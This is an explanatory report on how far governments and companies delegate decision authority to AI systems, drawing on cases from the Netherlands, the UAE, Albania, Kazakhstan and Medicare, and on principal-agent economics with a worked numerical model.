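# Delegating authority to AI systems: does it strengthen or weaken institutions?

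## What does it mean to give an AI system authority?

Delegating authority to an AI system means letting software make decisions that bind people in an organisation's name, such as whether a family gets help with its rent or how much tax a worker owes. Computers have been used in such decisions since the 1960s. Early ones stored files and printed letters, later ones applied fixed rules to forms, and current ones can read free text, plan a series of steps and use other software to carry them out. Supporters expect faster, more even-handed service and more time for officials to handle cases that need judgment. Critics expect leaders to know less about the decisions made in their names.

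The dispute is harder to follow than it needs to be because its terms are unsettled. Dutch agencies have let computers decide student grants since 1986, yet Verboeket and van den Brink (2026), in their chapter *Netherlands*, found no Dutch statute that defines an automated decision.

### One claim for housing benefit

Suppose a tenant whose working hours have fallen asks her city for help with the rent. The city's housing office is an institution, meaning a lasting organisation that makes decisions under rules and in its own name. Delegation means that one party, the principal, hands a task or decision to another, the agent, to carry out. The office's director is the principal of the caseworker and an agent of the elected council. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) puts the public at the top of that chain.

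"Agent" in this sense covers both people and machines. The term "AI agent" is narrower and means an AI system that plans and takes a series of actions towards a goal, using software tools. Economists developed the theory of principals and agents for people, who may shirk, while software doesn't shirk. Wuttke and colleagues argue that the theory still fits, because a system's output can differ from what the principal wanted for other reasons, such as skewed training data or a badly specified objective. The theory fits less well when a city buys a vendor's standard product, because the textbook principal dictates the contract, while the city accepts much of the product as the vendor designed it.

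Authority is the right to make decisions in an institution's name that bind others. Discretion is the room for judgment that a rule leaves to whoever applies it. If the city ties the award to income and rent, adding up the tenant's payslips involves almost no discretion. If the rule also allows extra help in "exceptional hardship", somebody has to judge whether her lost hours count.

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but if she knows much less than he does and their aims are similar enough, she does better to approve his proposal. Shareholders defer to boards in this way, and boards to executives. A caseworker who signs whatever award an AI system recommends likewise keeps formal authority but gives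 up real authority. Who gains it is less obvious than when one person defers to another. It may be the engineer who wrote the formula or the manager who chose the system's objective, and neither is named in the letter to the tenant.

### Four grades of delegation

The city could hand over the tenant's claim to different degrees.

1. The system recommends. It calculates an award, and a caseworker must approve it before it takes effect. That requirement is human sign-off, and a caseworker who departs from the proposal makes an override.
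2. The system decides unless a person objects. The award takes effect after a set time, perhaps two days, unless a caseworker stops it.
3. The system decides subject to appeal. The letter goes straight to the tenant, and no official looks at her claim unless she contests the result.
4. The system sets the rule itself. It works out from past data which households should qualify, or which claims deserve a fraud check, and every later claim runs through the result.

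Further down this list, the burden of getting a human to look at the claim shifts from the office to the tenant. Under human sign-off, the office must have someone review every claim. Under the two-day window, an official has to notice something wrong, and the decision stands if no one objects. Under appeal, the burden falls on the tenant, who probably knows less about the rule than anyone else involved. Once a system sets the rule, even a successful appeal may correct her award but leave the rule in place for the next tenant.

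Real offices mix the grades, usually by escalation, in which the system passes unusual or doubtful cases to a person. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, report that computers decided 77% of Dutch child benefit applications in 2014 and about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that citizens file each year. Civil servants got the rest, because the software had flagged possible fraud or because a child's birth abroad had left gaps in the data. Under this arrangement, officials handle the hard cases, but the agency has still delegated to the software the decision about which cases are hard.

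All four grades count as delegation only while the city can take the power back. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines an owner who can revoke or override an agent's goals as a principal, and treats the delegation as dissolved if nobody retains that authority. The distinction between formal and real authority applies here too, because a city that has dismissed its caseworkers keeps the legal right to take the power back but may have nobody left to decide the claims.

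### Autonomy and authority

Autonomy is how far an AI system acts without a person approving each step. It is a poor measure of the system's power, though writers on AI often use it as one. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a study of supply chains, distinguishes authority, which is the range of decisions an agent may make, from autonomy, which is how independently it carries them out.

Norway's housing aid shows how much authority a simple program can hold. The legal scholar Jon Bing, whom Zouridis and colleagues quote, described a scheme that had fully automated a "trivial type of legal decision" with software so conventional that nobody would call it artificial intelligence. The program didn't plan or choose anything, but it determined whether people got help with their housing.

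Now take an AI agent that spends a night in the city's archive, choosing its own searches and running its own code, and leaves a memo on likely mistakes in ten thousand old claims. No one approved a single step, so its autonomy is high. It cannot change one award, so its formal authority is nil. (It could still acquire real authority, if the director made a habit of acting on such memos unread.)

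Capability, or how well a system performs, is also a separate matter. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, because a developer can set it high or low for the same system. Its five levels are defined by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) likewise scores what an agent can do separately from what an organisation allows it to do, and the first score informs the second but doesn't determine it. Most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), so a better score reveals little about how much human involvement an agent will seek.

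Some experiments increase AI agents' autonomy and authority at the same time. The start-up Andon Labs put two agents, Mona and Luna, in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco, where they set prices, ordered stock and hired staff. Mona bought large quantities of supplies that did not match the café's menu. In the World Economic Forum article *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority*, Duet blames unclear boundaries and thin oversight as well as technical faults, and recommends a written record of what each agent may do. Such a record would be useful for limiting the damage from Mona's bad judgment, but it would not have improved that judgment.

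### From the caseworker's desk to the designer's

The modern study of discretion in public offices owes much to *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980). Lipsky argued that the daily choices of the officials citizens meet, such as police officers, teachers, welfare workers and lower-court judges, add up to the policy of the state, whatever the legislature intended. Managers could not eliminate this discretion, because some situations are too complicated for a script and others call for a response to the particular person. Adding rules did not reliably help either, because welfare regulations had grown so long and changed so often that staff could only enforce them selectively. Lipsky thought society was not ready to "abandon decisions about people and discretionary intervention to machines and programmed formats".

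*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how decisions in the Dutch student grants department moved from officials to computers over four decades. At first, officials had enormous leeway. They awarded some women less because women could sew their own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that he could pay for his own education. Computers came in during the mid-1960s. Each automated step required the earlier steps to follow a standard form, so officials' leeway kept shrinking. By the early 1980s, the process was formally recommendation with human sign-off, but officials did little more than press a button to accept or reject the computer's proposal. A new law in 1986 moved the office to decision subject to appeal. Clerks typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person assessed the application only if the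 student lodged an objection.

Bovens and Zouridis called the early department a street-level bureaucracy and the office of clerks and terminals a screen-level bureaucracy. They called the form then emerging, in which no official handles individual cases, a system-level bureaucracy. Discretion passed to the people who turned the law into software, who had to decide what each vague term meant. The designers of the student grants system built in one reading of the rules on travel expenses, and an administrative court later rejected that reading.

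Automation could change the law as well as its application. Before 1990, a Dutch driver who proved that a traffic sign was missing might get a lower fine from the prosecutor. After cameras and a central collection agency took over, fixed fines applied whatever the circumstances.

Bovens and Zouridis limited their account to "decision factories" that process thousands of similar cases under if-then rules, and left open what would happen in teaching or policing, where Lipsky found many of his examples. Zouridis and colleagues cite later Dutch research by Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that front-line staff still had discretion to interpret and that the computer system merely hid it. In their own update, Zouridis and colleagues add that software engineers gained further freedom after 2000, although ministers and senior managers kept formal authority and still had to approve each new application.

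### The case for delegation and the case against

The argument for delegation is that it completes the civil service's long effort to replace personal favour with general rules. A caseworker can favour a tenant she likes, misread a payslip or leave a file in a drawer without anyone else knowing. A program that applies a fixed rule gives two tenants with the same facts the same answer. It applies the council's rule to every claim, and if the rule proves mistaken, one correction fixes all later claims. Delegation also frees staff from routine work to spend time on complicated cases. Wuttke and colleagues cite an estimate of about a billion small government transactions a year in the United Kingdom, many of them routine. Software can also record every step it takes. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) concludes that AI, properly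 introduced, could make a bureaucracy more transparent and even more legitimate.

Critics can accept that AI systems are fast and consistent and still object to giving them authority. A form leaves out the fact that matters most in an unusual tenant's case, and an office without caseworkers has nobody to notice. The designer who defines "hardship" has never met the tenant and does not answer to voters. Officials who stop making these decisions forget how, so the city cannot take the work back when the system fails. The threat of losing rank or liberty restrains officials but not software. In a large staff, some officials will also question an abusive order or leak it, while a program carries it out immediately. Good early results make these problems harder to see. Wuttke and colleagues call this pattern "failure by success", in which efficiency wins support for wider use before anyone notices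 the loss of control.

### Two kinds of distance

People who complain that AI distances leaders from decisions conflate two kinds of distance. Information distance is how little a leader knows about the individual decisions made in her name. Responsibility distance is how little responsibility she feels for those decisions, or how little others assign to her.

Information distance and responsibility distance can change independently. A housing director with a good dashboard may know more about refused claims than any predecessor did, and still tell the council that the system decided. Her information distance is small, but her responsibility distance is large. A minister who has never seen a claim but must resign if thousands of them go wrong has a large information distance and a small responsibility distance. Information distance is also much older than AI. Aghion and Tirole observed that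 a country's president really controls only a small number of the executive's decisions.

Responsibility distance also exists without AI, since civil servants have long escaped personal blame for decisions that followed the rules. This works as long as someone higher in the hierarchy is responsible for those decisions and answers to voters. Schmitz and Bryson use the term "ethics sinks" for arrangements in which no one ends up responsible, and insist that these come from choices about technology and organisation and are not an inevitable result of using AI. If they are right, fixing an ethics sink requires someone to assign responsibility, and a better dashboard will not do that.

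### Five tests of a stronger institution

Whether delegation strengthens an institution depends on what counts as strength. The rest of this report uses five tests of strength, and an institution can pass one and fail another.

- Better service. Claims should get faster, more accurate and more consistent decisions, and the people who make them should notice. After 1986 the Dutch student grants office concentrated on processing forms, and complaints from students piled up.
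- The ability to find and correct its own errors. In the Dutch systems that Zouridis and colleagues studied, officials who withdrew a wrong decision could not always delete it from the record. They could only attach a note, and other agencies might already have relied on the entry.
- Answerability. An identifiable person must explain the decision, and someone must be able to make that person correct it or bear a penalty.
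- Retained human skill. Enough staff must still know how to decide a claim unaided, both to recognise a bad result and to take over if the city drops the system.
- Limits on what leaders can do. If a mayor wanted to cut off benefits in a district that voted against him, the law, the courts or the office's own staff should still be able to stop him.

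## What have governments and companies handed over so far?

Governments have announced far more delegation to AI systems than they have carried out. Nearly all members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, use AI somewhere in government. Earlier systems answered questions, but the newest ones take actions, and officials from several countries have formed the OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government to work out what that change requires. In *Governing with agentic AI* (2026), the group writes that AI agents could bring real value to public services, but that their capabilities are growing faster than the arrangements for governing them.

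The table sorts six cases by the four grades of delegation described above, which run from recommending a decision to setting the rule. Two of the six, Diella's procurement role and Mira, have not started yet.

| Case | Status | Grade of delegation | Who can reverse a decision | Who is responsible | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax-auditing agent, United Arab Emirates | Launched May 2026 | Recommends to staff | Tax authority, disputes committee, courts | The tax authority | Targets only |
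| Mira, assistant for permits and passports, United Arab Emirates | Opens March 2027 | Unsettled | The department that issues the permit | The institution that deploys it | Nothing yet |
| Diella, AI "minister" for procurement, Albania | In preparation | None yet; the government promises human decisions | Human officials | Nobody by name | Nothing on procurement |
| SKAI, AI board member, Kazakhstan | Announced 2025 | One vote among several | The board, or the state as owner | The board as a body | The appointment; its voting record would be the test |
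| WISeR, screening of treatment requests, United States | Began January 2026 | Refusals need human sign-off | Medicare, on resubmission or appeal | The clinician who signs, and Medicare | Spending avoided |
| Claude in Anthropic's own research | In use | Unclear; people supervise | Anthropic's staff | Anthropic | Share of work that Claude "leads" |

### Half of a federal government in two years

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has the most ambitious plan. The country is a federation of seven emirates, and the plan covers the federal ministries and agencies. In April 2026 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would move within two years to "Agentic AI for autonomous execution and decision-making". ("Agentic AI" is the industry's name for AI agents.)

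His statement, in Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, mixes several degrees of delegation. Its reference to autonomous decision-making suggests that no official sees a case before the system decides it. But he also called AI an "executive partner to support decisions", which fits a system that only recommends. He also expected it to "evaluate results and introduce improvements in real time". If those improvements include changes to who qualifies for a service, the system sets the eligibility rules. The statement is clearer that, over the two years, the government will assess ministers and directors general partly on how fast they adopt the technology.

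The wording has softened since. At the end of April the finance minister, Sheikh Maktoum bin Mohammed, told the Federal Tax Authority to prepare for "self-executing and self-leading" models, according to *Maktoum bin Mohammed chairs FTA Board of Directors meeting* (2026) from WAM, the state news agency. Middle East AI News' *UAE launches strategic track for federal Agentic AI project* (2026) reported that by August the project had adopted the principle "human leads, AI enables". The strategy the Cabinet approved on 25 November aims for "models supported by Agentic AI" across half of operations, services and procedures, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026).

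Some of this may be due to translation from Arabic, but it still matters for the count. A ministry whose clerks draft letters with an AI agent could claim a service "supported by" AI, even though the agent decides nothing. The government could therefore reach 50% while delegating a great deal or hardly anything.

In May the UAE Cabinet approved a first list of services in four categories (for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public) and told every ministry to form a team under its own minister, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. The Cabinet also approved training for 80,000 federal employees, from ministers to new recruits, in five groups: leaders, technical staff, specialists, the general workforce and people who will train others. By mid-October half of federal staff had finished their AI training,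 and the rest have until August 2027. The programme teaches people to use AI agents, but it may do little to preserve their ability to decide a case unaided, which the test of retained human skill requires.

The first four agents appeared later in May, and Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes a modest job for each. One supports procurement teams. Another helps verify data and review tax files. The "customer happiness" agent finds information for the human staff who answer the public, and the fourth manages IT services and helps technicians fix faults. No agent is described as deciding what a resident gets or owes. The agents involved in the public's business make recommendations at most, and the customer happiness agent only looks up information.

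### The limits announced in October

Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, gave the first detailed account of the plan's limits at a World Economic Forum meeting in Dubai on 14 October. He said officials had mapped every government service and found that about 70% could tolerate some use of AI. He said the risk of a mistake was too high in the other 30%, and the government was "not even looking at them" (Gulf News, *Every federal AI agent will be monitored*).

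He presented the 50% target as cautious because it is below 70%. But if both percentages count the same services, ministries must convert about five in every seven eligible services, including some that are difficult to convert. A service with "some" tolerance for AI may also be unsuitable for a system that decides alone.

His strictest limit was on decisions that would affect someone's livelihood, which he called "a red line". His example of a task safe enough for an agent was renewing a passport. Press accounts differ on the tasks in between. Gulf News reports that riskier services require stricter oversight, which would let an agent act while someone watches. Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026) reports that services needing more scrutiny are off limits to agents for now.

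Al Olama also disclosed an "agent control tower", a system that every federal AI agent must connect to. It logs each action and each "thought", presumably the intermediate reasoning that such models write out as they work. People and other AI agents continuously audit the logs to check that no agent exceeds its authority. This should help with the second test of a stronger institution, finding and correcting errors, because an auditor can trace a bad result to the step that produced it, including reasoning that would go unrecorded if a human caseworker did the work.

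But a log only records what an agent has already done. To stop a bad decision, someone has to hold it back before it takes effect. Al Olama pointed to how banks do this: one employee (the "maker") enters a payment and another (the "checker") approves it. Applied to AI agents, that rule requires human approval only if the checker is a person.

He said that if something harms a citizen, the institution that deployed the agent is responsible, which rules out blaming the software. This does not yet meet the test of answerability, which requires an identifiable person. The minister is the obvious candidate, since each ministry's AI team works under its minister.

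### Does a tax audit affect a livelihood?

The government had launched its tax-auditing agent five months before Al Olama described the livelihood rule. The two are in tension because a large tax bill with penalties can close a small shop.

They fit if the agent only checks figures and a human auditor decides what the shop owes, which is consistent with the job the government described in May. But in Zawya's *UAE tax system adopts proactive, smart solutions to serve society*, the tax authority's director-general, Abdulaziz Al Mulla, also listed risk assessment among its uses of AI. If a risk score helps determine which businesses auditors visit, it affects owners before anyone issues a bill, because an audit takes the owner's time and requires accountants' fees even when it finds nothing. Such a score decides nothing under a narrow reading of the livelihood rule, but under a broad reading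 it selects whose livelihoods are examined. It would then belong to the fourth grade, because a rule drawn from past data applies to every return.

The finance minister wants to go further. He told the authority's board in April that AI would be "making highly accurate decisions with unprecedented speed across all aspects of financial management", and that staff would move to planning and oversight. An agent that issued assessments by itself would cross the red line under almost any interpretation.

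A taxpayer can challenge an assessment in several ways, whichever tool the auditor used. The UAE's tax procedures law, *Federal Decree Law No. 28 of 2022* (Ministry of Finance), provides for a Tax Disputes Resolution Committee and names a competent federal court. *A new remedy in tax disputes in the UAE* (2023), a guide by the law firm Pepeliaev Group, explains that a taxpayer may first ask the authority for a review, and must ask it to reconsider before going to these outside bodies. These steps begin with an assessment, so they offer little to a business that objects to how the software chose it for audit.

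The same problem is more serious for work permits, because a foreign worker needs one to earn a living. Mira, an assistant through which people will apply for federal services in their own words, opens in March 2027. It will start with work permits, passports, health care and education, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026). If Mira only collects documents and passes them to an official, there is no conflict. If an agent decides, one way to respect the red line would be to let it grant renewals but leave every refusal to a person. Delay would still be a risk, because a worker whose application waits for human review may lose the job anyway.

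### What the UAE has measured

Most results since April come from individual emirates, which run their own services. WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026), a survey from 30 October, collects these results but gives no performance figures for the four federal agents.

Abu Dhabi's TAMM platform serves 3.8 million users, handles 95% of requests "using AI" and has completed more than 1.9 million cases through conversation with an AI system. The 95% could mean that AI read the requests or that it granted them, and granting them would be a much greater delegation of authority. TAMM also renews certain licences automatically, before the holder asks. The system does appear to make the decision in these cases, though holders who wanted the renewal rarely appeal against it.

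Ajman, a smaller emirate, announced in July that it had completed the UAE's first trade licence renewal by an AI agent. Dubai's electricity and water authority said it had made 16 of its 21 services "autonomous" in under 90 days. Thirteen of the 16 rely on the same payment reconciliation framework, so a single back-office change may account for most of the total.

These numbers show that the systems run and that people use them, but not how often the systems are wrong or how often staff override them. Better data exists for the federal tax authority's tourist kiosks, which process sales-tax refunds without a clerk and were already running in 2025. They took an average of one minute and ten seconds per request in early 2026. That is evidence for the first test, better service, but it covers only speed and comes from ordinary automation that predates the plan.

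The November strategy sets federal targets of cutting the time that government operations take by at least half and improving the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90%. The second target needs a definition. If accuracy means the share of decisions that are right, an office that gets 53% right cannot improve by 90%, because that would put it above 100%. The target may refer to a cut in errors or to a composite score, and either would require a baseline from before the government began using AI agents.

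### The case against the plan

Gabriela Ramos and Emilija Stojmenova Duh called the plan reckless in a Project Syndicate commentary within weeks of the April announcement. Ramos oversaw the drafting of UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, and Stojmenova Duh was Slovenia's minister for digital transformation. They cite earlier failures, including the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which governments used automated systems to wrongly demand money from families and welfare recipients. They point out that each failure involved one system in one agency, whereas the UAE wants AI agents across half its government.

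They see three dangers. The first is scale, because an agent's mistake may hurt thousands of people before anyone notices, while a caseworker's hurts one. The second is opacity. An agent takes many steps, each building on the last, so by the time the harm appears nobody can reconstruct the cause. The third is that the burden of proof reverses and citizens have to show that the machine is wrong. People who lack money, time or the language are least able to do that, and they suffer most. In one of their invented examples, a migrant worker loses his residency because the system cannot read his employer's filings. That system's work is close to what Mira will take on.

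Al Olama's October limits address part of this. The livelihood rule, if ministries apply it broadly, keeps agents out of the welfare decisions that make up most of the commentary's evidence. The control tower addresses opacity by recording the steps that Ramos and Stojmenova Duh expected to vanish. But Al Olama described a log for official auditors, and a citizen contesting a refusal would need access to the entries about her own case.

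The limits do less to prevent large-scale failures. They permit AI to handle passport renewals, where a fault could strand many travellers. Al Olama said who is responsible but did not say who bears the burden of proof.

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh also argue that a government that grades its ministers on speed of adoption "is not tracking what matters". This point about incentives probably matters more than any technical safeguard. Al Olama has since said that the measure of success is whether AI improves people's lives. Unless the April criteria have changed, a minister still improves his score with the leadership by moving a doubtful service out of the 30% and into the 70%. The livelihood rule would be firmest if someone other than the ministries decided which services it covers.

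### Albania's minister without decisions

Albania's Diella has a grander title than any AI agent in the UAE but has so far been given much less to do. It began as a chatbot that helped people use the e-Albania portal. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama made it a "minister" with a role in public procurement, where the European Commission regularly finds irregularities. In a recorded video address to parliament, the avatar said it had no personal ambitions or interests.

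A year later, the head of Albania's procurement agency, Reida Kashta, said the project was still in development, and officials had barely finished writing its technical specifications, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). Prosecutors are investigating AKSHI, the state agency that built and runs Diella. They allege that its managers rigged tenders worth tens of millions of euros for a criminal group, and its director-general is under house arrest. Nobody has found signs that the suspects used Diella.

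The affair is a fair test of the idea behind the appointment, that software takes no bribes. The people who configure the software can still take them, and automation shifts discretion to those people, as Bovens and Zouridis found in the Dutch grants office. The government never named a person legally responsible for Diella's decisions, and the opposition Democratic Party has asked the Constitutional Court to decide who is.

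Rama's government has since retreated from the original idea. In November 2026 Rama presented a new system of centralised purchasing. Diella will compile a file on each business from more than 40 public registers and oversee the drafting of specifications, the calculation of price ceilings and the evaluation of bids. Decision-making "will remain human", according to a translation of the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* ("The new model of centralised procurement"). The launch included a video message from Diella, which 24 Orë reported under the headline *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* ("Minister Diella presents the new model of centralised procurement").

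The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, hopes to bring AI into procurement by autumn 2027, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. Rama has also announced a second system, Gjoni, to work on particular procurement processes. Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created* reports that he promised losing bidders will be able to check every page of the process by hand. Those checks would do more for accountability than Diella's ministerial title did, provided the pages explain why the winner won.

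No tenders have been decided, so there are no results to measure. Rama said that contracts negotiated directly, without prior publication, fell from 31% of procurement procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year. If his figures are right, that drop happened before Albania's AI minister started work.

### A vote in Kazakhstan, a screen in Medicare

In October 2025 Samruk-Kazyna, the fund that holds the Kazakh state's stakes in large companies, announced that an AI system called SKAI would sit on its board with a vote. The vote gives SKAI an unusual kind of formal authority. If the board decides by simple majority with equal votes, SKAI's vote changes the outcome only when the human directors split evenly. Its real authority could be much larger if directors come to rely on its analysis before they vote, or close to zero if they ignore it.

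The board can reverse a decision by voting again, and the state can change the board. Assigning responsibility is harder. Penalties do not deter software, so the people who selected SKAI and chose the data it works from would have to answer for its vote. A record of how often SKAI disagreed with the human directors, and which side proved right, would show whether its seat adds anything to the board.

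In the United States, Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, began a trial called WISeR in six states in January 2026. Private companies use AI to screen requests for a short list of treatments that Medicare regards as prone to waste or overuse, such as skin substitutes and some knee operations. A licensed clinician must approve any refusal. This safeguard covers the decisions that can hurt patients, much as a human check on refused work permits would protect applicants in the UAE.

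A doctor can resubmit a refused request, and the ordinary Medicare appeals remain open once the programme denies a claim. Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending they avert, adjusted for quality, so they can make money by refusing requests. That makes the clinician's independence important, though whether this kind of human sign-off works is a separate question. Averted spending also rises just as much when the system stops a necessary operation as when it stops a pointless one. To tell them apart, Medicare would have to track what happened to the patients whose requests were refused.

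### Delegation inside companies

Companies can hand work to AI agents without a cabinet resolution, and much of what they report is how widely they use them. ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state-owned oil company, says it runs more than 115 AI agents in functions such as personnel, finance, procurement and auditing, and that staff have built 3,000 active models of their own. It is hard to tell from these totals how much authority the agents have, because an agent that schedules interviews would count the same as one that rejects applicants.

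Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has tried to measure how much of its AI research and development Claude directs. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that, as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of this work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

The company produced these numbers about itself and acknowledges using its own models to rate the work. But a model that rates too high would inflate the figures for both months, so the increase is more credible than the figures themselves, as long as the model and the categories stayed the same.

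The index tracks autonomy more closely than authority. Claude may plan and run a line of work while a person still decides whether to use the result. "Supervision" could mean that a researcher approves each experiment, which is the first grade, or that she steps in only if something looks wrong, which is the second. Anthropic's staff can discard a result or repeat an experiment, and the company bears the loss if one is wasted. Errors would be harder to reverse if staff failed to notice them before the work went into the next model, because that model's users would have had no part in the decision and no way to appeal against it.

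## When does economic theory favour letting the machine decide?

An office can give authority to an AI system that outperforms its staff and still end up with worse decisions, because people put less effort into finding good answers when someone or something else has the final say. Economists who study authority think a director would miss this effect if she tested the system against her staff and gave authority to whichever decided better.

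### What authority does to effort

Aghion and Tirole model delegation between a boss and a subordinate. The subordinate looks for a good project to propose, and the boss may also investigate. Neither initially knows what any project is worth, and some are so bad that picking one blindly is worse than doing nothing. If the boss keeps formal authority and learns what the projects are worth, she chooses her own favourite and the subordinate's search is wasted. He foresees this and searches less. If she gives him formal authority, he searches harder because she can no longer overrule him, but he may choose a project that suits him better than it suits her.

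A boss can also get some of this initiative without giving up formal authority. If she has too many subordinates to investigate every proposal, she will approve some poor ones. But because her subordinates expect less interference, they put more effort into their proposals. Aghion and Tirole conclude that in a sense the best-run organisations are always overloaded.

The boss should keep authority over matters she already understands well. Suppose she has a 90% chance of knowing the best project without further work, and the subordinate's favourite is worth 80% as much to her as her own. If he has authority and learns nothing, he follows her advice, and she gets 90% of the maximum on average. If he learns what the projects are worth, he picks his favourite and she gets 80%. She does better when he learns nothing, so she has no reason to motivate him to learn.

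This reasoning applies to decisions that take some searching for options, such as how to help a family in unusual trouble. Aghion and Tirole contrast this kind of work with monitoring, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, such as embezzling money, and closer checks make the subordinate behave better. Adding up a tenant's payslips is closer to monitoring, so an office loses little initiative by giving that job to software.

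Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, object that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority stays with the boss. If they are right, the boss's promise not to interfere motivates the subordinate, but only while he believes it. The same applies to caseworkers who are told they may override an AI system. If the director keeps reversing their overrides, they will stop looking for reasons to make them.

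### Putting an AI in the boss's place

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts this model by replacing the boss's own investigation with an AI system. The boss still decides who has authority, but now chooses between the AI and a human employee.

In the housing office, the decision might be how to help a family in hardship. The options include a one-off grant, a larger monthly award and a move to a cheaper flat. The director prefers the cheapest option that keeps the family housed, and the caseworker prefers a more generous one. Most other options would do harm, and doing nothing scores zero for both. The model needs six quantities:

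- E is the probability that the AI learns what every option is worth and so finds the director's favourite.
- e is the probability that the caseworker learns the same. It depends on his effort, which costs him g(e), and each further bit of effort costs more than the last.
- B is what the director gains from her favourite option, and b is what the caseworker gains from his.
- α is the share of B that the director gets from the caseworker's favourite. β is the share of b that he gets from hers.

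If the caseworker has authority, he picks his own favourite when he finds it and otherwise accepts the AI's suggestion, if it has one. The payoffs are:

- Director: eαB + (1 − e)EB
- Caseworker: eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e)

If the AI has authority, the order reverses. The AI's choice stands whenever it finds one, and the caseworker's proposal counts only when it doesn't:

- Director: EB + (1 − E)eαB
- Caseworker: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e)

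The caseworker adds effort until a little more would cost him as much as it brings in. Writing g′(e) for that extra cost, his effort satisfies:

- If he has authority: (1 − Eβ)b = g′(e)
- If the AI has authority: (1 − E)b = g′(e)

The left-hand sides show what he gains from knowing more. When he has authority, finding his favourite brings him b, but he gives up the chance E of receiving βb from the AI's suggestion. When the AI has authority, his knowledge is useful only if the AI finds nothing, which happens with probability 1 − E. Since β is at most 1, he never works harder under the AI's authority than under his own. Athey and colleagues call this drop in effort "falling asleep at the wheel". A smaller drop occurs even when he has authority, because a better AI gives him a better fallback.

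β has a surprising role here. If the caseworker likes the director's favourite as much as his own, so that β is 1, he makes the same effort whoever decides, and giving him authority achieves nothing. Authority motivates people who would mind losing the argument.

The equations also show that giving the AI authority centralises control in this model. The AI takes the role of Aghion and Tirole's informed boss, who can overrule her subordinate, here the caseworker. The director gets her preferred option more often, without having to look at the case.

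### A worked example

Let B and b both equal 1, let effort cost e²/2, and set α at 0.8 and β at 0.5. The extra cost of effort is then e itself, so the caseworker's effort is 1 − 0.5E under his own authority and 1 − E under the AI's. Putting these into the director's payoffs gives:

- AI decides: E + 0.8(1 − E)²
- Caseworker decides: 0.8 − 0.4E + 0.5E²

| AI's chance of finding the answer (E) | Caseworker's effort, AI decides | Director's payoff, AI decides | Caseworker's effort, he decides | Director's payoff, he decides |
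|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | n/a | n/a | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.700 | 0.75 | 0.725 |
| 2/3 | 0.33 | 0.756 | 0.67 | 0.756 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.800 | 0.63 | 0.781 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.908 | 0.55 | 0.845 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.50 | 0.900 |

The first payoff minus the second is E(0.3E − 0.2), which is positive only if E is above 2/3. Above that point, the AI should have authority over the caseworker. But the director could also do without the AI and get 0.80. Giving the AI authority changes that payoff by E(0.8E − 0.6), which is a gain only if E is above 0.75. So if the office has to use an AI that finds the right answer in 70% of cases, the AI should have authority over the caseworker, but the office would do better not to use it at all.

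AI advice with a human decision, the arrangement most governments prefer, is never the best option with these numbers. It beats having no AI only when E is above 0.8, and at those values AI authority is better still.

That result depends on the caseworker always finding an answer when he works alone. If his stake in the case falls by half, to b = 0.5, his effort also halves, and the director gets only 0.40 without an AI. With an AI at E = 0.5, she gets 0.60 if the AI decides and 0.6125 if it advises him. The boundary between human and AI authority stays at 2/3, because halving b halves both efforts and leaves their ratio unchanged. Below that boundary, the best arrangement is now for the AI to advise a human. So there is a good case for keeping a person in charge where staff are conscientious but miss a lot.

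An error in the working paper by Athey and colleagues hides some of this. When E is below α, the AI should decide if (1 − E)/(1 − E/α) is at least as large as the caseworker's effort when he decides divided by his effort when the AI decides. For effort costs of the form e^(1+γ)/(1+γ), that ratio of efforts is ((1 − Eβ)/(1 − E))^(1/γ). The working paper has the fraction upside down, with γ as the exponent. That would mean the AI should always decide when costs are quadratic (γ = 1), which contradicts the paper's own payoffs. At E = 0.5, for example, the first expression is 1.33 and the correct ratio of efforts is 1.5, so the caseworker should decide. The correction also reverses the paper's conclusion about γ. A high γ means that effort hardly responds to who is in charge, and this favours the AI because the director loses little by demotivating her staff.

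### Why a principal might want a worse AI

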